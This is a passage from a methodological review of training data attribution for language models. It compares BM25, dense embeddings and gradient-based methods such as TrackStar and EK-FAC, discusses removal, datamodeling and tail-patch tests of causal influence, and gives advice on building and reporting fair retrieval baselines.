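The eleven retrieval baselines did not include BM25. Two used MinHash, one used an embedding tuned on this kind of data, and eight used general text embeddings. Those eight came from four models (MiniLM, MPNet, BGE and Contriever), each searching with either the answer alone or the question and answer together. MinHash recall was between 0 and 0.5 percent, but this doesn't show that word matching fails, because the articles are much longer than the queries, which lowers MinHash scores. BM25 might do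 well on undisguised questions by matching an invented name.

*DataDignity* proposes two methods. SteerFuse combines MiniLM's text similarity with a score from the model's activations that estimates whether a document pushes the model's internal state toward the answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained to place answers near their source articles and away from wrong ones, including anti-documents. It was trained on 80 percent of the articles and tested on the rest. The table gives recall at 10 in percent, averaged over the nine models, with the best baseline picked separately for each model and type of question.

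| Question | Best of eleven baselines | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscated | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| With noise | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel is clearly ahead, but its lead doesn't always depend on access to the model under study. It can take its input from the model's hidden states, from MiniLM's embeddings of the text, or from both. The text-only version did best of the three on both the original and the indirect questions. On the original questions, its recall was in the high seventies, about 20 points above the best standard embeddings. That improvement came from training on examples of the task.

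The hidden states helped most on obfuscated questions, where their recall was more than three times that of the text-only version. This is the best evidence in *DataDignity* that a model's internals contain useful information that the text embedding misses. But the text-only version embedded the scrambled question along with the answer. For each of the nine models, the best baseline on obfuscated questions was a text embedding of the answer alone. These baselines averaged 39.1, not far below ScoringModel's 44.4. A fairer text-only version would also embed only the answer.

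It is also unclear whether the hidden states helped because the model had learned from these articles or because it represents disguised text well. Testing hidden states from the same model before it trained on FakeWiki could help distinguish these explanations. If they worked equally well, the ranker would be using the hidden states as ordinary text embeddings.

The published baselines may be too low for some models. On the original questions, the recall of SteerFuse and of MiniLM with question and answer differs by at most 1.2 points for five of the nine models. For the other four, SteerFuse's recall is about twice as high, such as 77.4 against 40.6 for Mistral-7B. Yet *DataDignity* reports in its ablation that SteerFuse beats the better of its two components by only 2.0 points on average, and that most of the benefit comes from MiniLM. If so, that better component would average about 40.3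 over all models and question types, more than the 37.3 reported for the best of the eleven baselines.

One explanation is that MiniLM ran differently as a baseline than it did inside SteerFuse. ScoringModel's largest reported gains on disguised questions, gains of 17.0 to 26.9 points, are for the same four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B). *DataDignity* suggests that larger models carry more recoverable information about their sources. But Qwen2.5-7B, which is about as large as two of the four, gained only 8.8 points, so low baselines could account for much of this pattern.

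*DataDignity* tested no gradient-based methods, and the other three studies did not compare them with an independent text embedding. So none of the four can show whether gradients still have an advantage over text embeddings when names and wording change. Chang and colleagues compared the two directly, and the text embedding Gecko beat the gradient-based method TrackStar by a wide margin, but their queries kept the names.

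## Whether the retrieved documents change the model

Almost all the comparisons so far scored rankings against labels, and a label can't show whether a document had any effect on the model. To find out, researchers have to change the training and measure the model's answer again. They do this by removing documents, training on random subsets of the data, or adding one more training step.

### Three tests of causal influence

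The removal test follows the definition of causal influence most closely:

1. Rank the training documents for a query or a set of queries.
2. Remove the top-ranked documents.
3. Train a new model on the rest with the same settings.
4. Compare its accuracy on the queries with that of a model trained on everything.

A bigger drop in accuracy means that the ranking found more of what the model needed. Each combination of ranking and number of removed documents requires several training runs, because models trained on identical data with different random seeds can give different answers about the same fact. One removal experiment by Yu and colleagues took about 260 fine-tuning runs of a 300-million-parameter model.

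The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues proposed, tests the scores of all the documents and not just the top ones. The experimenter draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, each containing, say, half of it, and trains a model on each. The attribution method then predicts each model's output on the query by adding up its scores $\tau(z,q)$ for the documents in that subset. If $f_q(S_j)$ is the actual output of the model trained on $S_j$, the score is

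$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f_q(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. For example, suppose a method gives documents A, B, C and D scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0. It predicts 7 for the subset {A, B}, 5 for {A, D}, 3 for {B, C} and 1 for {C, D}. If models trained on these subsets give the correct answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the method has swapped the first two, and the correlation is 0.8.

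This test works for any method that scores each document, including BM25. Park and colleagues used it on image classifiers and on BERT, a small language model, which they trained to predict whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK scored 0.589 on the BERT task. When they replaced its gradients with activations from the layer before the output, the score fell to 0.195, so the gradients contained information about the effects of training that those activations lacked.

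The drawback is that the test requires a lot of compute. Park and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 500 trained models. For a large language model, 100 runs on half of the data would use as much compute as 50 complete pretraining runs.

Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score because neither of these tests is feasible at pretraining scale. They start from the finished model, keep the pretraining settings, and take a single training step on one retrieved document. Then they measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They repeat this from the same starting point for each of the top ten documents and average the changes over documents and queries.

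For 5,415 queries, this takes about 54,000 steps per method, each on one document. Pretraining processed 1,024 passages per step for 187,000 steps, so each method's gradients take about as much compute as 53 steps of pretraining. This makes the test practical for large models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports tail-patch scores for a model with 70 billion parameters and linear datamodeling scores for one with 124 million.

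Other papers use the same name for slightly different measurements, so scores from different papers are not comparable. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a version that takes one step on a single batch of the top documents and measures the change in log-probability.

### What one more training step does

The table gives the average change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points, for the 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues:

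| Documents | T-REx sentences | C4 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | +0.52 | – |
| BM25 | +0.41 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | +0.31 | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | +0.35 | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | +0.65 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | +0.90 | +2.11 |

(On C4, the dot product and the cosine also scale each gradient entry by its typical size.)

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but a training step on one of TrackStar's documents raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as a step on one of BM25's. This was also true with both sets of reworded prompts, and when Chang and colleagues counted only the top one, three or five documents.

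Even the labeled sentences raised the probability less than TrackStar's results did. A method that ranked the T-REx sentences perfectly by the labels would therefore score lower than TrackStar on this test.

Part of the reason is that the model already answered about 70 percent of these queries correctly, which left little for a sentence stating the fact to add. On those queries, the labeled sentences raised the probability by 0.32 points and TrackStar's results raised it by 0.69. On queries the model got wrong, the figures were 1.10 and 1.42. TrackStar's gain was thus more than double that of the labeled sentences on the first group, but only about 30 percent larger on the second. BM25 was well behind TrackStar on both, with gains of 0.30 and 0.66.

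The plain dot product of gradients did worse than BM25 on both pools, so using the model's gradients doesn't by itself make a method better at finding influential documents.

Chang and colleagues didn't test random documents, which would have shown how much any sentence from Wikipedia raises the probability. The nearest substitute is TRAK, which almost never ranked a supporting sentence near the top in this experiment. The sentences TRAK retrieved lowered the probability by 0.02 points, which suggests that BM25's 0.41-point increase came from the documents it chose.

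### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues classified TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each query to see what it finds instead, using the entailment model to detect support and string matching to detect names. For facts whose subject and answer appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 percent of the results supported the fact, and about another 40 percent matched at least part of the subject's or the answer's name.

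Some of these passages may make an answer more likely for every question of the same kind. A model trained on text that mentions "New York" very often may give it as the answer to any question about a city. Across all queries, 62 percent of TrackStar's results contained at least part of the answer.

Other retrieved documents match part of the subject's name. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The top result is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second is a one-line comment on a song by a third Alemayehu, with "Addis Ababa" in its title. From text like this, a model could learn that people called Alemayehu tend to be Ethiopian and then guess Ethiopia's capital.

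A passage can also teach the relation without mentioning the subject or the answer. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top result explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It could have taught the model that places often take their names from people with similar names.

In other cases, the passage supports the answer in more than one step, as when van Scheltema's birth in Amsterdam suggests that he spoke Dutch. Some results are probably noise, such as the comics podcast for the Cadillac query.

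Partial matches were especially common when the model was wrong. For 1,592 queries that the model answered wrongly, Chang and colleagues traced the answers to training passages and found that only 7.1 percent of the top passages supported them. Many of those answers weren't really wrong. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the labeled answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. A much larger share of the passages matched only part of a name, which is consistent with the model guessing from similar names.

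These explanations are plausible but mostly untested. The tail-patch scores are averages over ten passages and thousands of queries, so they don't show that the political scientist's biography affected the answer about Shumye.

### The circularity objection

One can object that the tail-patch test measures almost exactly what gradient-based methods compute. As in the derivation of TracIn, a step of plain gradient descent on document $z$ lowers the loss on the query by about the step size $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. That loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer, so the probability changes by

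$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,p\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

For a given query, $\eta$ and $p$ are the same for every document, so ranking documents by the dot product of gradients also ranks them by their predicted tail-patch scores. BM25 wasn't designed to predict the next training step, and its lower score might reflect only that.

That explanation seems incomplete, because unit normalization raised the plain dot product's score from +0.35 to +0.65 on the T-REx sentences and from +0.04 to +1.95 on C4. If the explanation were complete, normalization should have lowered the score, because it discards the size of the document's gradient, and a larger gradient means a larger step. The test doesn't limit how much a document may change the model in other respects, so nothing in its design favors this correction.

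Chang and colleagues conclude that normalization removes noise, so the method finds documents with a larger effect on the answer. This is a fairly good reply, since the dot product did worse than BM25 on a test that seems to favor the dot product.

This reply is incomplete, however, because Chang and colleagues trained with Adafactor, an optimizer that can limit the size of a single update. If that limit was active, passages with very large gradients would have moved the model less than the formula predicts, and normalization would have improved scores on the test after all.

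Even if the reply succeeds, saturation is a second problem. It affects both the test and the gradients because both start from the finished model. If the model learned a fact from a document early in training, that document may now have a small gradient and a low tail-patch score. The method and the test would then both indicate that the document has no influence, although the model might never have learned the fact without it. Detecting this mistake requires retraining.

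### Removing documents and retraining

Park and colleagues ran the first removal test of BM25 on FTRACE-TREX in 2023. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and picked 50 facts that it learned during fine-tuning. As in other work, BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding the sentences that state the fact, with an MRR of 0.77 against 0.42.

They then removed the top 500 training examples for each fact, about 18,000 of the 1.56 million examples altogether, and fine-tuned new models on the rest. Removing TRAK's selections lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 34 percent, and removing BM25's lowered it by 10 percent. Removing all 10,780 examples labeled as stating one of the facts lowered it by only 12 percent.

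Park and colleagues took this as evidence that TRAK's low MRR was due to a flaw in the benchmark. They distinguished fact tracing, which a search engine can do, from what they call behavior tracing, which requires a method that depends on the model.

The smaller drops may not be real, though. Park and colleagues measured them against the original model, which answered all 50 facts correctly because they had picked only facts it got right. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026, they also retrained models with nothing removed. These models got only 86 percent of their 50 facts right on average, so changing the seed alone caused a 14-point drop. The two experiments used different facts, so one can't subtract the 14 points from the earlier results, but that drop is larger than the ones Park and colleagues found for BM25 and for the labeled examples.

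Yu and colleagues removed the same number of examples for every method and measured each drop in accuracy against the models with nothing removed. The table shows these drops, in percentage points, for three numbers of removed examples. The last column covers other facts the model had learned about the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces.

| Examples removed | 2,000 | 5,000 | 11,522 | Other facts, same relations (11,522 removed) |
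|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, original | 13 | 25 | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 15.3 |
| Dot product, original | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Dot product, log-odds | 8 | 22 | 22 | 8.4 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.4 |
| All labeled as stating the fact | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1.1 |

EK-FAC beat BM25 even with its original loss, which gave a drop of 30 points. Switching to log-odds gradients raised the drop to 44 points, and then using only the ten highest token scores raised it to 46.

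TRAK's result depends on that change of loss. Removing the examples selected by TRAK in its original form lowered accuracy by 8 points, compared with 15 for BM25. The BM25 figure has a standard error of 5 points because it comes from only three retrained models, so BM25 may not be ahead. But TRAK no longer has the large lead it had in 2023. Yu and colleagues computed its scores from one model instead of averaging over ten, removed fewer examples and used a fairer comparison, and any of these could explain the difference.

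The improvement from log-odds gradients also conflicts with an earlier result. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's correction factor, which converts log-odds gradients back toward cross-entropy, raised the linear datamodeling score from 0.391 to 0.499 in an image classification test. Yu and colleagues got a larger drop in accuracy by leaving this factor out. The experiments differ in models, data and tests, so it is unclear whether log-odds gradients are better for text or just better for finding a small set of documents to remove.

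The last column shows that some of the examples found by gradient-based methods teach a general pattern. Removing EK-FAC's log-odds selection lowered accuracy on other facts about the same relations by 15.3 points, against 2.4 for BM25. Subtracting this side effect still leaves EK-FAC well ahead, with a net drop of about 29 points against 13 for BM25. But BM25's effect is more specific to the target facts, which matters to someone who wants a model to forget one fact and keep the rest.

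Removing every labeled example has surprisingly little effect. Park and colleagues suggest that the labels may contain errors, or that models may combine facts. For example, one sentence might say that the largest pyramid is in Giza, and another that Giza is in Egypt. A model could infer from the two which country has the largest pyramid, though neither sentence would count as stating it. Models could also learn from patterns, so a sentence calling people from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help a model learn that people from Korea are called "Korean."

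Pretraining may also matter, because mT5 may have partly learned these facts from Wikipedia before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may then have taught it how to answer this kind of question more than the facts themselves. If so, the examples that matter most would be those that teach the pattern of the answer, as the side effects in the table suggest.

### How redundancy hides an effect

Removing a few documents can cause only a small drop even if they influenced the model. In the Function Bindings task of Yu and colleagues, models learned every fact perfectly from five or more documents. Suppose fifty documents state a fact and a method correctly finds ten of them. A model trained without those ten would still learn the fact from the other forty, so the drop would be zero even if the ten had contributed as much as any others.

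The 50 facts in FTRACE-TREX have 11,522 labeled examples, or about 230 each. Removing 2,000 examples takes away an average of 40 per fact, so even a method that picked only labeled examples would leave about 190. BM25's drops of 3 and 5 points at the smaller removal sizes are therefore weak evidence against it. Its drop of 15 points came when its selection contained most of the labeled examples.

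In the last row of the table, no labeled example remained and accuracy fell by only 9 points, which redundancy among the labeled examples can't explain. The model must have been able to get most of the answers from somewhere else, whether from sentences the labels missed, other kinds of examples or pretraining.

The linear datamodeling score has the same weakness. If fifty documents state a fact, a random half of the training data contains about 25 of them. The chance that it contains fewer than five is about two in ten billion. Nearly every model trained on such a half would learn the fact, and the small differences between the models' outputs would come mostly from other documents and random variation, so a method that found all fifty documents could still score poorly.

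The tail-patch score avoids this problem because it adds a document instead of removing one, although saturation can still hide an effect.

### Tracing text that the model wrote

All of these tests used short factual answers. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, traced whole passages that a model had generated. They trained two small models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts to trace facts and one on Project Gutenberg books, mostly older literature, to trace style.

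DABGO starts from the generated text. It makes two copies of the trained model and trains each on that text for ten steps, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then computes the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by how much their loss differs. This assumes that if training on a passage influenced the output, training on the output will also change the model's loss on that passage. DABGO needs no gradients for the training passages, but it has to run the whole training set through the model twice.

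Berdoz and colleagues used a batch version of the tail-patch test and took the size of the change regardless of direction. If $p$ is the likelihood of the generated text before the step and $p_k$ is its likelihood after a step on the top $k$ passages, the score is $|p_k-p|/p$. These are the average scores in percent:

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
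|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

On Wikipedia, BM25's top-ranked passage changed the likelihood about 100 times as much as a random passage, and more than DABGO's top-ranked passage did. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to strong word overlap between the generated sentences and the training text. With more passages, DABGO's had a larger effect than BM25's.

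BM25 did worse on the books, where the generated text had few distinctive names to match. One prompt came from a battle scene in a Civil War novel. Gecko and DABGO both found passages from the same battle in the same book, but BM25's first result came from a different novel, from a scene where a performance disgusts the narrator.

Berdoz and colleagues found that TrackStar did little better than random passages, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. Berdoz and colleagues did not adapt TrackStar to the queries, but that can't explain much, because on the T-REx sentences it scored +0.87 without the adaptation and +0.90 with it. The smaller models, the longer outputs or a difference in implementation could be the reason.

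The averages may also be unstable, because a likelihood can't fall by more than 100 percent but can rise by any amount. The Wikipedia test had 25 queries, so one text whose likelihood rose thirtyfold would add 116 percentage points to the average. The score also ignores direction, so it counts a passage as influential even if it makes the generated text less likely.

The circularity objection applies to DABGO too, and perhaps more strongly. To a first approximation, its score is also a product of the two gradients with a curvature correction, and both the score and the test ignore the sign of the change. Berdoz and colleagues therefore checked DABGO by retraining. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for a generated text, at most 0.6 percent of the Gutenberg training set, and trained new models on the rest. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the loss on the generated text more than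 removing the top passages from BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. Retraining is the right kind of check, but this one covered only four texts.

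## How to build and report a retrieval baseline

Several of the results above depended on how the experimenters set up BM25. Rewording the prompts raised BM25's MRR on the T-REx sentences, and BM25 did much better on Sindlinger and colleagues' facts when they ranked by the correct sentence alone. If the baseline is too weak, a gradient-based method can beat it without using anything the model learned. A baseline that is too strong, usually because it draws on the labels or was tuned on the test queries, makes a good attribution method look useless.

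### The query

The first decision is which text to search with. Akyürek and colleagues used the words of the prompt and the answer together, and Anders and colleagues joined each prompt to the model's response. *DataDignity* ran most of its baselines both with the answer alone and with the question added. *DebugLM* used only the response, to keep the prompts from dominating the similarity scores.

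*DebugLM* proposes training a language model to name the dataset behind its own answer. The researchers trained the model on five datasets and gave each one a tag. For comparison, three retrieval baselines assigned each response to the dataset that contained the most similar training response. A separate classifier with a billion parameters learned to recognize the five datasets from their responses. The table gives the percentage of correct assignments for Llama-3-8B:

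| Method | Invented authors | Medical advice | Unsafe requests | Misconceptions | Multiple choice on weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 82.4 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 96.6 | 98.8 | 95.5 | 81.1 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Text embedding | 99.5 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Separate classifier | 99.0 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 92.1 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Model that names its source | 98.6 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 84.8 | 100.0 | 95.9 |

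Leaving out the prompt made the baselines too weak in another test. *DebugLM* turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions and told the model to output only a letter. The retrieval baselines' accuracy dropped sharply, to nearly 0 percent on the misconceptions, while the tagged model still named the right source most of the time. The paper treats this as decisive evidence that the model traces knowledge rather than surface similarity. But the baselines had only the letter as input, while the tagged model had the question. A baseline that compared the question with the training questions might also have done well.

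Including the prompt in the query can also weaken BM25, because BM25 gives a prompt word as much weight as an equally rare word in the answer. Gradient-based methods usually compute the query's loss only on the answer's tokens, so the prompt matters only through its effect on that prediction. Deleting the words shared by every prompt of a given type can reduce this problem for BM25. In the Carleton College example, a sentence with "United States" instead of "USA" scores about 14.4, while an unrelated sentence that repeats the template scores 17.4. Removing "located", "following" and "country" from the query leaves the first score at 14.4 and lowers the second to 5.3. This adjustment is fair if the method being compared with BM25 also corrects for shared wording, as TrackStar does.

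The query also needs an answer, either the model's own or the correct one. To explain a mistake, the search has to use the model's wrong answer. For example, Chang and colleagues' model identified the word "Présent" as English, so a search with "French" would look for the source of an answer the model didn't produce. The labels have to match the answer used in the query. If they mark documents that support the correct answer, a baseline that searches with that answer has an unfair advantage over a method that traces the model's wrong one.

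Longer outputs help BM25 by giving it more words to match. Berdoz and colleagues traced whole generated sentences, and BM25 results on those may not carry over to one-word answers, or vice versa.

### Splitting the text into words

BM25 counts words, so you first have to split the text into words. Akyürek and colleagues split their text at spaces and removed the markers for the blanks. Splitting only at spaces leaves punctuation attached, so BM25 treats "Warsaw," with a comma and "Warsaw" without one as different words and misses the match.

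This choice may have mattered a lot on their synthetic benchmark. Splitting at hyphens as well would reduce the four names of each invented entity to two, one with an Arabic numeral and one with a Roman numeral. If all forms are equally common, both entities would then match the query in one in four correct examples instead of one in sixteen. That is about 15 of the 62 correct examples, enough to fill the top ten. BM25's precision at 10 was 52 percent and would probably have been much higher, even though BM25 still couldn't match Roman numerals to Arabic ones.

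Aliases raise a similar problem. The simplest way to let a search for "USA" find "United States" is to add a list of aliases to the query, but then a document that uses several names for the same country gets points for each. Replacing all the aliases with a single token, in both the query and the documents, avoids this.

An alias list can also make the baseline too strong. If the benchmark's builders used the same list to decide which documents count as correct, the baseline partly reproduces the labeling rule. It is safer to take the aliases from another source, or to report results with and without them.

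Dropping stopwords is usually harmless, but not when two queries differ only in a function word, so Sindlinger and colleagues kept them. Their pairs include "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore", where every word except "not" cancels in the difference between the two scores. If the software drops "not", every document scores zero and the ranking is arbitrary. Some common stopword lists also include "himself" and "herself", and using one would have cost BM25 its perfect precision on reflexives.

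### Documents, length and tuning

The next decision is what counts as one document. In FTRACE-TREX, a sentence occurs in several training examples, each with a different word blanked out. Akyürek and colleagues gave each sentence the score of its highest-scoring copy, since otherwise copies of one sentence could take up much of the top ten. They also indexed the blanked-out word with the rest of the sentence. Without that word, the baseline would have missed the most important name in some examples.

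Long documents need different handling because a fact may take up only one sentence. BM25 can score short overlapping windows and rank each passage by its best window, much as Chang and colleagues' entailment model judged C4 passages. A passage that states Curie's birthplace once would then no longer be penalized for its other text. This version is a natural baseline for Yu and colleagues' repaired methods, which also score a document by its best parts.

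Most comparisons leave BM25's $k_1$ and $b$ at their defaults, which is reasonable if nobody tunes the attribution method either. But tuning can greatly affect gradient methods. Akyürek and colleagues found that leaving out unit normalization lowered TracIn's MRR on the earlier checkpoints by 32.9 points, and leaving out the optimizer's scaling lowered it by 7.2.

BM25 won there without any tuning, so the imbalance strengthens the conclusion. If TracIn had won, BM25's settings could have explained the loss. Tuning BM25 takes little effort. One can try five values of each of its two settings on a few hundred queries and keep the best of the 25 combinations. Those queries must not be part of the test, and the attribution method should get the same queries for choosing its layers, checkpoints and corrections.

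### The candidate pool

A method's score depends on which documents it has to rank. Akyürek and colleagues could not feasibly compute gradients for the whole training set, so for each query they ranked only the correct examples, the 100 examples BM25 scored highest, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random ones.

Including BM25's top 100 in the candidate pool gives BM25 almost the same score as its full ranking would. If its first correct example is seventh in the full ranking, the six above it are in the pool too, so the example is still seventh. If BM25 finds no correct example in its top 100, the query adds less than 0.01 to the sum of reciprocal ranks under either ranking. The pool also includes examples with the same answer because the attribution methods tended to retrieve such examples.

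For every method except BM25, the score on the pool is an upper bound on the score on the full training set, because the pool leaves out most of the wrong examples. A method that loses to BM25 on the pool therefore also loses on the full set, but a win on the pool might not hold there.

The gap between the two can be huge. Suppose a query has one correct document, and each of $M$ wrong documents has an independent probability $p$ of ranking above it. The expected reciprocal rank is

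$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{M+1}}{(M+1)\,p}$$

With $p = 0.001$, the correct document ranks above 99.9 percent of the wrong ones on average. Its expected reciprocal rank is 0.86 among 300 wrong documents. Among 19.6 million, about 19,600 wrong documents rank above it, and its expected reciprocal rank is 0.00005.

Chang and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they reran TRAK, whose MRR fell from 0.401 on a small pool to 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences. The small pool had hidden TRAK's faults because nobody had added the sentences most likely to mislead TRAK, although the pool contained those most likely to mislead BM25. Adding every method's top results would make such a pool fairer, but finding them requires running every method on the full set at least once.

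The number of correct documents also affects the reciprocal rank. FTRACE-TREX has an average of 83 correct examples per query, counting copies of the same sentence. With 83 correct and 300 wrong examples, a random order would have an expected reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with about 0.07 if only five were correct. The average of 83 is probably raised by some very common facts, since a baseline that only matched the answer had an MRR of 0.145. Still, an MRR of 0.401 on a small pool is hard to interpret without the score of a random order on the same pool.

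Small pools can also distort BM25's word weights. Suppose a pool of 300 sentences for the Curie query contains 180 with "Curie" and 24 with "born". If the software counts words only in this pool, "Curie" has a weight of 0.51 and "born" has a weight of 2.51. In the earlier pool of a million sentences, the weights were 8.51 and 2.53. The experimenter should therefore count words in the full training set, even when BM25 ranks only a small part of it.

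*DebugLM* may have run into a related problem. BM25 scored zero on the multiple-choice dataset, which the paper attributes to the short outputs. But ROUGE-L also compares words, and it got all of those responses right. A more likely cause is that the researchers built a separate index for each dataset and compared the highest scores across indexes.

Suppose the response is the letter "B". In an index of 1,000 multiple-choice answers, 250 are "B", so the letter has a weight of 1.4. In an index of 1,000 medical answers, two contain "B", as in "vitamin B", so its weight is 6.0. If the matching answers are of average length for their index, BM25 assigns the response to the medical dataset. A single index for all five datasets would give "B" the same weight everywhere, and the length correction would then favor the one-letter answers.

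A baseline also needs a rule for handling ties. BM25 gave three sentences in the Curie example the same score, and only one of them states the fact. The reciprocal rank is 1, 1/2 or 1/3, depending on where that sentence is placed among the three. Software that keeps tied documents in their original order would give BM25 a 1 if the experimenter listed the correct documents first when building the pool. Averaging over all orders gives 0.61. The rule matters even more for a same-answer baseline, which gives every matching document the same score.

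### Filtering by words before ranking by influence

Some studies use word matching to choose the documents that an influence method then ranks. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that calculating gradients for every training sequence took too much compute, so in some experiments they kept only the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF scores for each query. They warned that this step "significantly biases the results". If two queries turn up different influential sequences, the filter may be the cause rather than the model. The filter also removes sequences that influence the output without sharing its words, which they considered some of the most interesting cases. As an alternative, they processed many queries together, so that they computed each training gradient only once per batch of queries.

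Anders and colleagues ranked 100,000 documents with both BM25 and EK-FAC, using 100 prompts and the responses of OLMo2-1B. On average, the two top-100 lists shared 11 percent of their documents, and 28 percent of EK-FAC's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. A BM25 filter that kept 1,000 documents would therefore have discarded 72 of the 100 documents that EK-FAC ranked most influential, compared with 99 for a random filter of the same size.

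Anders and colleagues nevertheless recommend using BM25 to choose the candidates and the influence method to reorder them, because this saves so much computation. That may work well in a practical tool, but in an evaluation, part of the result comes from the BM25 filter, and the experimenter has to measure that part separately.

This requires two more rankings of the filtered pool, one in random order and one in BM25's order. Suppose the filter keeps 100 documents per query and 30 of them are correct. A random order then has an expected precision at 10 of 0.3, so an influence method that reaches 0.4 improves on the filter alone. But if BM25's order reaches 0.5, reordering by influence made the list worse. The filter also limits how many correct documents the method can find, because no later step can recover one it removed. The 2022 pool avoids this limit by including every correct example,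 but that is possible only when someone has already labeled them.

### Which controls to run

Word overlap, which BM25 measures, is only one possible explanation for a high score. The composition of the pool can also raise it, for instance, and a random ranking shows by how much. The table lists six controls, four already used in attribution research and two that are only proposals so far.

| Control | What it helps rule out | Status |
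|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | The pool contains so many correct documents that any order scores well, or any document changes the model this much | Established |
| Same answer | The method only finds documents with the query's answer | Established, but uncommon |
| Document length, longest first and shortest first | The method mainly prefers long or short documents | Proposal |
| BM25 | Shared words are enough | Established |
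| Dense text embedding | Similar meaning is enough | Established |
| Same gradient method on a model that never trained on the documents | Gradients match related texts whether or not the model learned from them | Proposal |

The random control matters for tests of causal influence as well as for rankings. When Berdoz and colleagues ran their tail-patch test on the Gutenberg books, random passages changed the likelihood of the generated text by 43 to 50 percent. BM25's top passage changed it by 76 percent, which would have looked far more impressive without the random control.

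The length control is easy to run and worth including because document length can affect attribution scores. Plain dot products favored long C4 passages, while unit normalization favored fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." On the version of CATT with distractors, sorting by length would rank every real document above every distractor, but it would not help find the right function among the real documents.

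The main risk with the dense embedding is choosing a weak one. Anders and colleagues left embeddings out of their comparison, although they expect embeddings to do better than BM25. Testing two or three recent models on held-out queries and using the best one would make the control more convincing. If the attribution method was trained on labeled examples, a text-only model should be trained on the same examples. The separate classifier in *DebugLM* was trained this way and identified the source slightly more often than the tagged model did, which suggests that the responses alone contained enough information to tell the five datasets apart.

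A gradient-based method may rank documents well even if the model never trained on them, because the model represents related texts in similar ways. Running the same method on a second model that was not trained on the documents tests for this, which no text-only ranking can do. If the method finds the correct documents equally well on the second model, its score on the first is no evidence that it traces what the first model learned.

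Akyürek and colleagues came close to this control when they ran TracIn on checkpoints from before fine-tuning. TracIn did better on those checkpoints than on later ones, so its success didn't depend on the fine-tuning. But mT5 was pretrained on Wikipedia, so even the earlier checkpoints weren't free of this material.

Invented facts would allow a cleaner test, because the original model can't have learned them. For pretraining, Sindlinger and colleagues already have suitable pairs of models. Ranking the same sentences using gradients from the model trained on the filtered corpus would provide the control without further training.

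The second model should have had about as much training as the first. A model with little training may do worse simply because it represents text poorly. Saturation can have the opposite effect, since a model that hasn't learned the fact has larger gradients for the words that state it. A small difference between the two models is hard to interpret for these reasons, so it helps to repeat the comparison with log-odds gradients, which reduce saturation.

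### What to report

A single average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose that for 900 of 1,000 queries, at least one correct document contains both the subject's name and the answer, worded as in the query, and that for the other 100, no correct document does. BM25 has an MRR of 0.70 on the first group and 0.10 on the second, while a gradient-based method has 0.60 and 0.50. BM25 has the higher overall MRR, 0.64 to 0.59, but the gradient-based method is far better on the second group, where matching names isn't enough to find a correct document. Only a split by word overlap would show this. The text embedding's results need the same split, since it may do just as well as the gradient-based method on the second group.

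Uncertainty should come from comparing the methods query by query. If $d_i$ is the difference between two methods' reciprocal ranks on query $i$, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ independent queries is

$$\text{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

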